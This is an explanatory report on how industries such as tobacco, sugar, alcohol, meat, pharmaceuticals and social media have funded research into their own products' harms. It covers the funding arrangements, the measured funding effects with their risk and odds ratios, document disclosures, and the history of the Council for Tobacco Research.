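# Industry Funding of Research into Its Own Products' Harms, from Tobacco and Oil to Big Tech and Frontier AI

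## What it means for an industry to fund research on its own products' harms

Companies often pay for research into whether their own products cause harm. Cigarette makers have funded studies of lung disease, sugar refiners studies of tooth decay, oil companies studies of the climate, and social media companies studies of teenagers' mental health. Much of this work is ordinary and useful. A manufacturer usually knows its product better than outsiders do, and drug regulators require companies to run trials before they can sell a medicine. According to the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, ties between medical researchers and companies have brought important benefits, particularly new tests and treatments. But a company that funds a study of its product stands to lose money if the study finds harm. Whether that compromises the research depends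 a good deal on how much control the company keeps over it, which has varied widely.

### Five arrangements

Any project is easier to judge once you know who chose the research question, who holds the data and who decides whether the results are published. The table describes the usual case for five common arrangements, though individual contracts differ.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the question | Who holds the data | Who decides on publication |
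|---|---|---|---|
| In-house research | The company | The company | The company |
| Commissioned study | The company, with the researcher's agreement | Either side, depending on the contract | Often the researcher, sometimes with a company veto |
| Industry grant-making body | Researchers propose, the body's reviewers pick | The researchers | The researchers, who may want another grant |
| Gift or endowment to a university | The university's researchers, within a subject the donor named | The researchers | The researchers |
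| Collaboration that depends on company data | Both sides, within what the data can answer | The company | The researchers, often after a company review |

In-house research gives a company control over everything, including what gets published. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany, INBIFO, to study how second-hand smoke affects animals. Its coordinator, the Swedish professor Ragnar Rylander, passed the findings to executives in the United States, who decided which ones to release. Lisa Bero describes the outcome in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, using the industry's internal papers. The company published a study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea, but did not publish evidence that the smoke drifting off a lit cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales.

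In a commissioned study, a company orders the work and an outsider signs it. The sugar industry commissioned a review of diet and heart disease that appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. *In defense of sugar*, a study of the industry's public relations, recounts that the review's senior author chaired Harvard's nutrition department. Even when authors disclose the payment, readers may not learn who controlled the study. Tobacco companies paid for a study of Japanese married couples that Japanese investigators were supposed to be running. Bero reports that a law firm representing the companies managed the project and an industry scientist supervised it. An industry consultant was the sole author of the resulting 1995 paper, which acknowledged money from "several companies of the tobacco industry" but did not disclose the roles of the law firm and the industry scientist.

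A grant-making body stands between the companies and the researchers. The best known is the Council for Tobacco Research, but the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three American tobacco companies set up in 1988, shows more clearly how much the choice of reviewer matters. Between 1989 and 1993 the center awarded about $11.2 million to projects reviewed by a board of scientists and about $4.0 million to projects reviewed instead by a board of tobacco executives. Of the projects the scientists reviewed, 70% dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Almost two-thirds of those the executives reviewed concerned second-hand smoke, and most of those measured how much smoke people were exposed to rather than its effect on health. Although the same center funded both groups, the projects the executives reviewed were close to commissioned research.

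A gift or endowment gives the donor the least say over any particular study. The donor still picks the recipient and the general subject, and the university may hope for further gifts. The company's benefit is harder to see in any one paper. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025) argue in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* that tobacco companies improved their reputations by funding leading academics and could use those scientists to win influence. Some universities now refuse all tobacco money.

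A research collaboration may depend on a company's data but not its money. A university can pay its own researchers in full, yet the manufacturer may hold the only good records of how people use its product. The company then influences the research by deciding which records to share, with whom and for how long.

### Why companies pay

A company may fund research on its product's harms because it wants to know what the product does, needs evidence for a regulator or a court, wants a better reputation, or employs people who are honestly worried. It can have several of these motives at once. In April 1978 Ernest Pepples, general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, described four uses of the Council for Tobacco Research in a memo to the chairman, which Bero quotes at length. Pepples wrote that the companies had organised the council as a public relations effort and that its research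 also discharged a legal responsibility. He also described a political need for quick answers to anti-smoking groups, and special projects meant to find scientists and doctors who could serve as witnesses in lawsuits or before legislators.

The motives can conflict. When Philip Morris decided which applications to fund, it considered whether a project would add to the company's credibility. In the same year as Pepples's memo, a polling firm advised the industry that its best answer to worries about passive smoking was "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence" that the smoke did no harm. A company that wants to be believed has some reason to fund good science by respected researchers, but its lawyers have reason to steer those researchers away from certain questions.

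Two accounts of the sugar industry's early research give different purposes, and both may be accurate. According to *Sugar Association Marks 75-Plus Years* (2019), in the trade publication Sugar Producer, growers and refiners came together in 1943, under wartime rationing, to study sugar's role in food and explain it to the public. *Private Interests and the Start of Fluoride-Supplemented High-Carbohydrate Nutritional Guidelines* quotes a blunter purpose from internal records: "to protect the existing markets for sugar and to produce new ones". People who thought sugar was wholesome could have supported both aims. By 1950 the Sugar Research Foundation, which the industry had set up, was telling its members in a report that its dental research aimed to control tooth decay by means other than eating less carbohydrate. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific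 Agenda*, read this as a strategy to deflect attention from sugar. Their reading is well supported, since the foundation conceded in the same report that evidence tended to implicate sugar. The foundation's commercial interest shows in its decision to rule out eating less carbohydrate as a remedy, but the people there need not have been indifferent to children's teeth.

### Conflict of interest

Someone judging a question has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain from one answer, whether or not this sways their judgment. The National Academies define a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, promotion or a favour to a friend, will unduly influence judgment about a primary one, such as sound research or a patient's welfare. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition, but the National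 Academies committee states that money is not necessarily the more corrupting of the two.

Under this definition, a researcher can have a conflict of interest and still judge well, so pointing out the conflict is not an accusation. Researchers often take offence anyway and reply that they would never let money influence them. The committee answers that outsiders can seldom establish a person's motives, and that influence, even from small gifts, may work without the person noticing.

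Some researchers make a better reply, which is that people should judge their results and ignore their income. This is a strong argument in science, because other scientists can check a result if they have the data and the methods. The committee points out that many people who rely on research cannot check it, and that those who can may finish only after the damage has occurred. Many research decisions also have decent reasons on each side, and readers have to trust whoever made them.

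Institutions can also have conflicts of interest. Gilmore and colleagues say a public body has one whenever a partner's interests could pull it away from its main purpose. In their view, the conflict comes from the company's drive for profit, and the product determines only how much harm follows. This usefully corrects the idea that tobacco companies were a special kind of villain. Taken at face value, though, their definition applies to a bicycle maker as much as to a cigarette maker, so a university could use it to identify a conflict but not to decide how worried to be.

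Public health groups also have a position to defend, and Bero expects them to select and interpret evidence in ways that emphasise harm, just as industry groups do to minimise it. But she stresses that sponsoring, publishing and criticising research is expensive, and that companies can afford far more of it.

### Bias, fraud and honest error

Bias is a systematic lean towards one answer. It can enter through the choice of question, the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, so a study may be biased even if every number in it is correct. Fraud means inventing or altering data, or knowingly misreporting them. Honest error is an unintended mistake, and over many studies such mistakes should hurt sponsors about as often as they help them.

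Two studies by a single organisation, both with money from the Center for Indoor Air Research, show the difference between fraud and letting an industry choose where data is collected. The later study concluded that good ventilation could keep indoor air clean despite moderate smoking, and witnesses cited it before numerous government agencies. A congressional subcommittee investigated and found altered and fabricated data. For the earlier study, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, had selected the sites where the researchers measured smoke, so the overall picture could have been wrong even if every reading was accurate.

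Other cases are hard to categorize. The Japanese study of couples was meant to support an industry argument about misclassification. Some people who tell researchers they have never smoked in fact have, and since smokers tend to marry smokers, researchers may blame a spouse's smoke for harm caused by the person's own smoking. This is a legitimate scientific concern, but one of the original investigators, E. Yano, had kept the data and reported that the published analysis left out results that did not support the argument, and that the full data changed the conclusion. Readers could not have learned from the paper alone whether the analyst left out data for a good reason, a bad one or one he had never examined.

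Reviewers who look only for poor methods may miss biased studies, since Bero reports no consistent association between industry sponsorship and poor methods. Companies also fund distraction research, which is sound research on other causes of a harm, to draw attention away from their products. Gilmore and colleagues argue that peer review cannot deal with this research because there may be nothing technically wrong with it.

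A company with a conflict of interest can also be right. When the US Environmental Protection Agency classed second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer in humans in its 1992 risk assessment, tobacco companies attacked the methods. Some of their criticisms were valid, and the agency improved the report in response, although the volume of industry comments probably delayed the report.

### How outsiders learned what companies intended

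Historians can find bias in published papers, but they usually need letters and memos to learn what a sponsor was trying to do. Whistle-blowers circulated tobacco company documents in the mid-1990s, and two settlements in 1998 made millions of the companies' internal documents public. One settled a lawsuit by Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield, and the other was the Master Settlement Agreement with the attorneys general of 46 states. The University of California, San Francisco opened a library for the documents in 2002, according to Calisphere's *UC San Francisco Library, Industry Documents Library*, and the campaign group U.S. Right to Know puts the tobacco collection at 14 million documents. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds later agreed to pay $6.25 million to support public access, the Justice Department announced.

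Even this record has gaps, some of them deliberate. Tobacco companies had lawyers select and supervise research partly so that legal privilege would keep it out of court. In a 1986 memo, a Brown & Williamson lawyer advised that the firm's sister companies abroad should "cease producing information" that could help people suing the industry.

There is far less evidence about sugar. In 2010 Cristin Kearns used a Google search to find it in the papers of Roger Adams, an organic chemist who had advised the sugar industry's research foundation. The files came to 319 documents and 1,551 pages. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on this one source and could not interview the people involved. An adviser's files contain what the industry chose to send him, and perhaps little of what its executives told each other.

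The UCSF Library gathers industry documents from lawsuits, freedom of information requests, partner libraries and private collections. Its archive on opioid makers, run with Johns Hopkins University, holds more than 6 million documents. U.S. Right to Know has given the library over 200,000 pages on food and agrichemical companies. Much of Facebook's research on Instagram and teenagers first became public through a leak in 2021.

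Lawsuits have since brought out social media companies' internal documents as well. In January 2026 The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) reported that cases in California were unearthing embarrassing documents from several technology companies. That August, a group of US states took Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to trial in Oakland and accused it of hiding its research on teenage addiction, according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) explains that the states relied heavily on internal research and messages that Meta had to hand over in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side must produce relevant documents. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes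 an internal goal, found in Meta's documents, to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to declining mental health.

Plaintiffs choose which documents to quote, and this case ended without a verdict on their interpretation. Meta settled eight days after the trial opened, for up to $17 billion according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reported the judge's approval the same day.

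Evidence of intent is most plentiful for industries whose companies have lost or settled large lawsuits, and those industries are not a representative sample. Bero acknowledges that industry examples may predominate partly because legal discovery exposed them. A company that has never had to release its internal documents will tend to look better than tobacco companies do, whatever those documents contain.

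### Chronology, 1943 to 2026

- **1943:** The US sugar industry founds the Sugar Research Foundation.
- **1954:** US tobacco companies form the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research.
- **1967:** The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes the heart disease review that the sugar industry commissioned.
- **1971:** The US government launches a tooth decay programme whose call for research incorporates 78% of a sugar industry submission.
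- **1977:** A company scientist briefs Exxon's executives on how burning fossil fuels could warm the climate.
- **1988:** Three tobacco companies set up the Center for Indoor Air Research.
- **1989:** A US government trial finds that two drugs for irregular heartbeat raise the risk of death.
- **1998:** The Master Settlement Agreement opens millions of tobacco documents to the public.
- **2018:** The US National Institutes of Health cancels a trial of moderate drinking that alcohol companies were helping to fund.
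- **2019:** Facebook pledges $7.5 million to the Technical University of Munich for an institute on the ethics of AI.
- **2021:** Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaks internal research on Instagram and teenagers.
- **2023:** Four AI developers and several philanthropic donors announce a fund of more than $10 million for outside research on AI safety.
- **2026:** Meta settles the states' lawsuit over the harm its platforms do to young people.

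## Do sponsored studies reach different conclusions?

Published studies allow a broader test of company influence than internal documents do. If sponsorship does not affect findings, sponsored and independent studies of the same question should favour the product about equally often. The funding effect is the measured tendency of sponsored studies to reach results or conclusions that favour the sponsor more often than other studies do.

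Researchers test for a difference by gathering the published studies on a question, sorting them by who paid, and counting how many in each group favour the sponsor. They usually report a risk ratio, which is the share of one group with an outcome divided by the share of the other group with it. If 60% of sponsored studies and 40% of other studies favour a product, the risk ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Careful researchers count results separately from conclusions, since authors can recommend a drug even when their trial found little benefit.

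Comparisons of sponsored and independent studies can understate or overstate the effect of funding. Sponsored studies that don't disclose their company funding, also a concern in research on social media, are counted as independent, which makes the effect look too small. Someone who knows who paid for a study may be more likely to classify its conclusion as favoring the sponsor, which makes the effect look too large. The better comparisons therefore hide the funding source from the people who classify the conclusions.

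### Drugs and medical devices

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where trials usually name their sponsors and are similar enough for researchers to combine. The standard estimate comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review pooled 75 papers that each compared sponsored studies with others. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

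| Outcome, sponsored against other studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies find that a drug works, a risk ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies do. If sponsorship caused the whole difference, roughly one in five of the favourable sponsored results would not have been favourable under a different funder, though there is no way to tell from the ratio which ones. Sponsored papers' conclusions also match their results less often. If they matched in 90 of every 100 independent papers, they would match in only about 75 of every 100 sponsored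 ones.

The estimate for harms has the highest risk ratio in the table but is too imprecise to show whether sponsorship affects safety results. Its confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from sponsored studies reporting favourable safety results a third less often than other studies to reporting them almost three times as often. Cochrane's reviewers rated the quality of this evidence as very low, compared with moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions. This gap matters because the dispute over cigarettes or sugar is about harm, whereas the best-measured funding effect concerns whether drugs work.

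Poor methods do not explain the difference in conclusions. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how they randomised patients, whether staff could foresee who would get which treatment, how many patients dropped out or whether authors reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment (risk ratio 1.25). An earlier review of 30 studies, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), reported that none of the 13 that examined methods found industry research to be of poorer quality.

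The effect does not appear everywhere. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical research, and only five of them found an association with sponsorship. In *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain After Third Molar Extraction* (January 2026), Rufato, Prado and colleagues reported no association across 430 trials of pain relief after wisdom tooth removal. Of the trials they could classify, 111 of 127 sponsored ones had a statistically significant result on pain, against 76 of 98 unsponsored ones. That is a risk ratio of about 1.13 (rough confidence interval 0.99 to 1.28), so the data are consistent with no effect and also with an effect the size of Cochrane's. Another 182 trials did not disclose whether they had a sponsor.

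### Passive smoking and the odds ratio

The figures for tobacco are much larger. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero's *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998) classified 106 reviews by their conclusions and by whether their authors had tobacco industry ties.

| Authors | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | Did not conclude this | Total |
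|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Without such ties | 10 | 65 | 75 |

The shares are 94% for authors with ties and 13% for the rest, which gives a risk ratio of 7.0. Many researchers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it. Here the odds are 29 to 2, or 14.5, for authors with ties and 10 to 65, or about 0.15, for the rest. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 94.

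Both figures are correct, but when an outcome is common, the odds ratio can be much larger than the risk ratio. A share cannot exceed 100%, so with 13% in the comparison group the risk ratio could not have passed 7.5, whereas odds have no upper limit. If one more author with industry ties had concluded that passive smoking was harmless, the risk ratio would have risen from 7.0 to 7.3 and the odds ratio from 94 to 195. Barnes and Bero reported an odds ratio of about 88 after adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer review. Reading that as "88 times as likely" would overstate the difference more than tenfold.

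The same arithmetic explains much of the apparent conflict between the two medical reviews. The 2003 review gave an odds ratio of 4.05, while Cochrane gave a risk ratio of 1.27. If 60% of independent studies favour a drug, an odds ratio of 4.05 implies that 86% of sponsored studies do, which is a risk ratio of only about 1.4.

A count like this alone cannot show which group is biased, but other evidence settles the question for passive smoking. Bero recounts that the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had both concluded by 1986 that second-hand smoke causes disease.

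### Food and drink

The question is less settled in nutrition, where companies fund much of the research. Katan's *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (2007) describes an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 papers on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, including 35 intervention studies, such as human trials. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

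*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) examined 17 systematic reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain. Systematic reviews gather all the studies on a question by a stated method. Two researchers who did not know how the reviews were funded classified their 18 conclusions. Five of the six conclusions from authors with food industry ties were that the evidence did not establish a link, compared with two of the 12 from other authors. The risk ratio is 5.0, but the confidence interval is wide, from 1.29 to 19.34, because there were so few reviews. The other conclusion among the six came from a review that declared a tie to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which, judging by its name, may have had little financial interest in soda sales.

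Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues acknowledge that the independent researchers may have been the biased ones, through prejudice or a reluctance to publish null findings. They think this is less likely than bias in the sponsored research, and point out that the two largest and best trials in children found that sugary drinks cause weight gain.

Artificial sweeteners are a useful test case because competing industries also fund research on them. In *Correction*, Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020) amended their earlier study of reviews on artificially sweetened drinks. They reported favourable conclusions in 18 of the 22 reviews by authors with food industry ties and in one of the nine others. The four unfavourable reviews in the first group had received money from competing industries. If company-funded scientists were merely less worried about food additives, those four reviews should have been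 favourable too.

The largest recent study, *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026), examined 500 studies of meat and reported that those with industry ties were "16 times more likely" to reach favourable conclusions. That figure is an odds ratio, adjusted for study design and quality. In the raw counts, 54 of 78 studies with industry ties were favourable, compared with 28 of 323 without, which gives a risk ratio of about 8. That gap is still very large, and it does not depend on a few odd papers. The other 99 studies, whose ties were unclear, fell in between, with 23% favourable, which suggests that some of them had undeclared sponsors.

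Rao (2021), in *Industry-Funded Research and Bias in Food Science*, studied whole grains, which most people already regard as healthy, and found a much smaller effect. Rao paid online workers to rate thousands of abstracts from −1 for bad news about health to +1 for good news. On comparable topics, industry-funded abstracts scored 0.083 higher, or 4.1% of the scale's range. For corn, rice and wheat, where industry funds the largest number of papers, the gap was 8% to 9.5%. One plausible reason the effect is small is that a cereal company has less to gain from biasing research when independent scientists already consider its product healthy.

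### Alcohol and the heart

Many studies have found that light drinkers have healthier hearts than non-drinkers, but scientists have argued for decades about whether alcohol is the reason. McCambridge and Hartwell (2014), in *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol on cardiovascular disease?*, examined 84 studies that followed drinkers and non-drinkers over time. They found no sign that industry funding affected findings on deaths from all causes, deaths from cardiovascular disease, or coronary heart disease cases and deaths.

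For stroke, by contrast, drinkers had 0.88 times the non-drinkers' risk in the eight studies with possible industry funding and 1.07 times the risk in the ten without it, although the second estimate was also compatible with no harm. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). However, McCambridge and Hartwell counted even very loose ties as possible industry funding, such as a university having once taken alcohol industry money for health research. Only two studies had the closest ties, and they showed slightly less protection than those with loose ties, the opposite of what one would expect if funding explained the difference.

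The gap was wider among reviews than among individual studies. In *Alcohol, cardiovascular disease and industry funding*, Golder and McCambridge (2021) identified 60 systematic reviews. All 14 by authors who had ever received research money from the alcohol industry concluded that low doses of alcohol protect the heart, compared with 25 of the other 46. Other scientists also cited those 14 more than twice as often per year as the rest. Golder and McCambridge state that their study "does not provide proof of bias" and mention an alcohol industry analysis that found no link between industry funding and reported health effects.

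| Subject | Source | Favourable, with industry ties | Favourable, without | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive smoking (reviews) | Barnes and Bero | 29 of 31 | 10 of 75 | 7.0 | 94 |
| Meat (all study types) | Teimouri and colleagues | 54 of 78 | 28 of 323 | 8.0 | 24 |
| Artificially sweetened drinks (reviews) | Mandrioli and colleagues | 18 of 22 | 1 of 9 | 7.4 | 36 |
| Sugary drinks (reviews) | Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues | 5 of 6 | 2 of 12 | 5.0 | 25 |
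| Alcohol and the heart (reviews) | Golder and McCambridge | 14 of 14 | 25 of 46 | 1.8 | No finite value |
| Dental pain relief (trials) | Rufato and colleagues | 111 of 127 | 76 of 98 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Risk ratios vary between fields partly because of arithmetic. If most independent studies in a field are already favourable, sponsored studies can't be favourable much more often. Another reason is that reviews leave more to their authors' judgment than randomised trials do. Researchers also tend to look for funding effects where they already suspect them, so the high figures for tobacco and meat are a poor guide to the average industry.

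### Does the money cause the difference?

Cochrane's reviewers concluded that company sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but their data show only a correlation. Companies choose which studies to fund, and they may back better drugs, pick easier comparisons, hire scientists who already agree with them or study only promising questions. Any of these choices could produce a risk ratio above 1 without anyone altering a finding.

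A trial's result depends partly on what the product is compared with, because beating a placebo is usually easier than beating a rival. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of industry-funded trials, most of which compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. In the dental trials, 88% of sponsored studies included a placebo comparison, compared with 58% of unsponsored ones.

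*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same pair of drugs under different funders, so the choice of drugs to test can't explain why results differed by funder. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, and in one of the three with other funding. Paroxetine, another antidepressant, beat a placebo by 16 percentage points in trials where its manufacturer had a stake (47% of patients responded, against 31%) and by two points in trials where it had none (25% against 23%).

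Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, Oostrom found that a drug's average advantage over the other treatments in its trial was 0.35 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results vary. Sponsorship by the drug's own company added 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage. Oostrom also confirmed that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors, so simple comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored trials mix the effect of those choices with the effect of funding.

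The effect was larger still, at 0.25, when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, where rival companies had opposite interests in the same pair of drugs. Two rivals cannot both own the better drug, so it is hard to attribute the effect to the sponsors' good judgment. Accounting for the years since approval reduced the effect only to 0.14, which suggests that little of it comes from companies running their trials early, when a drug happens to look unusually good.

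This is the best evidence that funding itself changes what doctors read. It comes from studies of psychiatric drugs, mostly antidepressants, in which an observer scores each patient's symptoms. The effect may differ where outcomes are harder to dispute.

Oostrom traces most of the effect to unpublished studies. Companies were more likely to publish trials in which their drug did well, and this pattern was much weaker for drugs without a sponsor in the trial. Adding the 77 unpublished trials that Oostrom could find reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. Many more must exist, because only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in Oostrom's data. If the data included only one in four of the trials that were run, and the missing ones resembled the known unpublished trials, the effect would shrink by about 90%. Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise,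 and a milder assumption gives 50%.

Measured features of trial design, such as dose, length and patients' age, accounted for about 4%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a much larger share. Missing trials help explain why Cochrane's quality checks found so little. Inspecting a published trial can show whether its staff concealed the treatments properly, but not how many trials with less favorable results the company left unpublished.

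Missing trials cannot so easily explain why the passive smoking reviews disagreed, because authors on both sides could read the same published literature. They must have selected or interpreted it differently, and some may have held their opinions before any company approached them. Rao tested whether prior opinions explain such differences by comparing papers that the same scientists had written on the same topic with and without industry money. Across all grains, the industry-funded papers were more positive by 3.6% of the scale, which could be chance. For corn, rice and wheat, the gap was 12% and unlikely to be chance. Settled views cannot account for that gap because they would affect both sets of papers. However, the test used only 288 abstracts, and a scientist may take different projects to different funders.

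The alcohol reviews are more vulnerable to this objection. Eleven of the 14 with industry histories came from two networks of co-authors, so they represent far fewer than 14 independent opinions. Alcohol companies may have persuaded these scientists, but the same count could also result from industrial selection, in which industry funds researchers whose honest methods already tend to favour it.

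Choice of topic may also explain some of the alcohol result. Thirteen of the 14 reviews with industry histories studied broad outcomes such as cardiovascular disease, while most of the others studied specific ones such as stroke or high blood pressure. If alcohol affects these conditions differently, both groups could have reported their evidence correctly. Teimouri and colleagues adjusted for the design and quality of the meat studies but not for which disease each one examined, so choice of topic could affect their estimate too. Rao looked for selective choice of topics in grain research and found little sign of it. Companies were no more likely to work on topics with good news, though they were slightly less likely to work on topics unrelated to health.

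Food companies as a whole seem to be more selective about the questions they fund. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of food industry research projects in which 40% concerned physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food. A study of exercise and obesity may be accurate, but a comparison of studies about soft drinks would never count it as a favourable result. A risk ratio compares only the results of studies that somebody has funded, so it does not reflect a company's decision to avoid a dangerous question altogether.

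## The Council for Tobacco Research and research that avoided the question

A company can avoid a dangerous question and still spend heavily on research. Suppose cigarette makers paid for a hundred studies of lung cancer that covered genes, viruses, diet and air pollution but never smoking. Every study might be accurate, and doctors might use some of the results for decades. But someone who read the list would think scientists had little idea what caused the disease. Distraction research misleads people through its choice of questions and what the sponsor tells the public about the answers, so critics cannot refute it as they would a false study.

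Distraction research is hard to recognise from a single paper, because a biologist who studies tumour viruses does the same experiments whoever pays. A fairer test is to compare the whole programme with what the sponsor promised to investigate, and then look at how the sponsor used the results. The Council for Tobacco Research is unusually easy to test this way because the companies behind it made their promise publicly and later had to release its files.

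### A public relations firm recommends research

The Harvard historian Allan Brandt, a government witness against the tobacco companies, described the Council's origins in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*. In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a study comparing 684 American lung cancer patients with people who did not have the disease. Richard Doll and Bradford Hill published a similar study of almost 650 patients in Britain. Both pairs concluded that smoking was an important factor. By late 1953 at least five such studies had appeared, and that December Wynder reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice had given 58% of them cancerous tumours. Company scientists were following this work. Claude Teague, a researcher at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the evidence in February 1953 and concluded that studies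 of patients tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer.

On 14 December 1953 the heads of most of the big tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They had stopped meeting in 1939, after a conviction for price fixing. They had called in the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and had in mind a committee for public information. John Hill, the firm's head, doubted that just calling the harm unproven would work, because it might look self-interested. He advised them to sponsor new research instead, and two weeks later they approved the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Timothy Hartnett, the president of Brown & Williamson, became its first chairman. The day after the Plaza meeting, he had written that one of the "roughest hurdles" would be handling "significantly negative research results, if, as, and when they develop".

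The committee announced itself on 4 January 1954 in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement written by Hill & Knowlton executives that ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities. The companies said they believed cigarettes did not injure health, and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also pledged to support research "into all phases of tobacco use and health". The companies decided to run the programme themselves, although many scientists had urged them to give the money to the National Research Council, the American Cancer Society or the National Cancer Institute, any of which could have chosen the projects independently.

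### Scientists' grants and lawyers' projects

The Council's last scientific director gave its fullest defence in testimony for the companies, *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. The committee took the name Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. It funded scientists at universities, hospitals and research institutes, and never had a laboratory of its own. A Scientific Advisory Board rated the scientists' grant applications, and the scientific director used the ratings to decide which to fund and how much to give. Company representatives sat on a separate board of directors, which set the annual budget.

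According to McAllister, the directors had no part in choosing grants, with one known exception. In 1978 they authorised lawyers to check that projects fell within the Council's legally permitted activities. For several years afterwards, lawyers who also represented one or more of the companies reviewed some applications.

The companies had more influence over who made the choices. Hill & Knowlton executives and industry scientists picked the first scientific director, C.C. Little, a biologist and former university president. Little leaned towards the theory that some people's constitutions predisposed them to cancer, and argued that concentrating on cigarettes could delay the search for the disease's basic origins. He described himself as "an ultraconservative about cause and effect relationships". Kearns and colleagues point out that his associate director, Robert Hockett, came from the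 sugar industry's research foundation. Little may have been entirely sincere, because an industry that wants a question to stay open can look for a scientist who honestly thinks it is open.

W.T. Hoyt, the committee's executive secretary, had come from Hill & Knowlton and had no scientific background. In 1955 he wrote that the committee's major purposes were "Research and Public Relations". Hill & Knowlton representatives attended the advisory board's meetings until 1964.

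From 1966 to 1990 the Council also administered money for what it called special projects. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) alleged before the racketeering trial that lawyers recommended these projects and the companies approved them. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), published in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, had examined the lawyers' role using leaked Brown & Williamson papers. In a dispute over 305 documents about special projects, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York (1997) repeated an earlier finding that the sponsors had selected the projects to further "the economic interests of the tobacco industry". One special project had a budget of $855,000 to develop ways of measuring people's exposure to tobacco smoke in the air, according to Frontline's *Act III, Scene 3*. Like most of the second-hand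 smoke projects that executives chose at the Center for Indoor Air Research, it dealt with exposure rather than harm.

Outsiders could easily confuse the two kinds of funding. In 1998, when the Council was a defendant in a lawsuit brought by the state, the Minnesota Daily reported that the University of Minnesota had done millions of dollars' worth of studies for the Council since 1956. Critics told the paper that the university had dealt with an independent board for basic science, while industry lawyers controlled a second, informal board for special projects. A university that knew only about the independent board had little reason to suspect anything.

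### How much of the research was about smoking?

Wolinsky (1985) reported in *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* that the Council put its total spending at $83 million on 865 projects in 279 institutions, or about $96,000 a project. Most of the money since 1954 had gone to research on smoking and health, but by 1985 the Council was spending about half its funds on research unrelated to smoking.

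People who counted only direct tests of the effects of cigarettes found a much lower share. In 1958 three scientists from British tobacco companies toured the United States and met the advisory board. They reported that almost all the projects it supported had no direct relation to smoking and lung cancer, and that the committee had done "little if anything constructive". With one exception, everyone they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. Their report is strong evidence because they worked for the industry and had no reason to side with its critics. Brandt, studying 1954 to 1964, also concluded that most of the money went to research on genetic and environmental theories of cancer.

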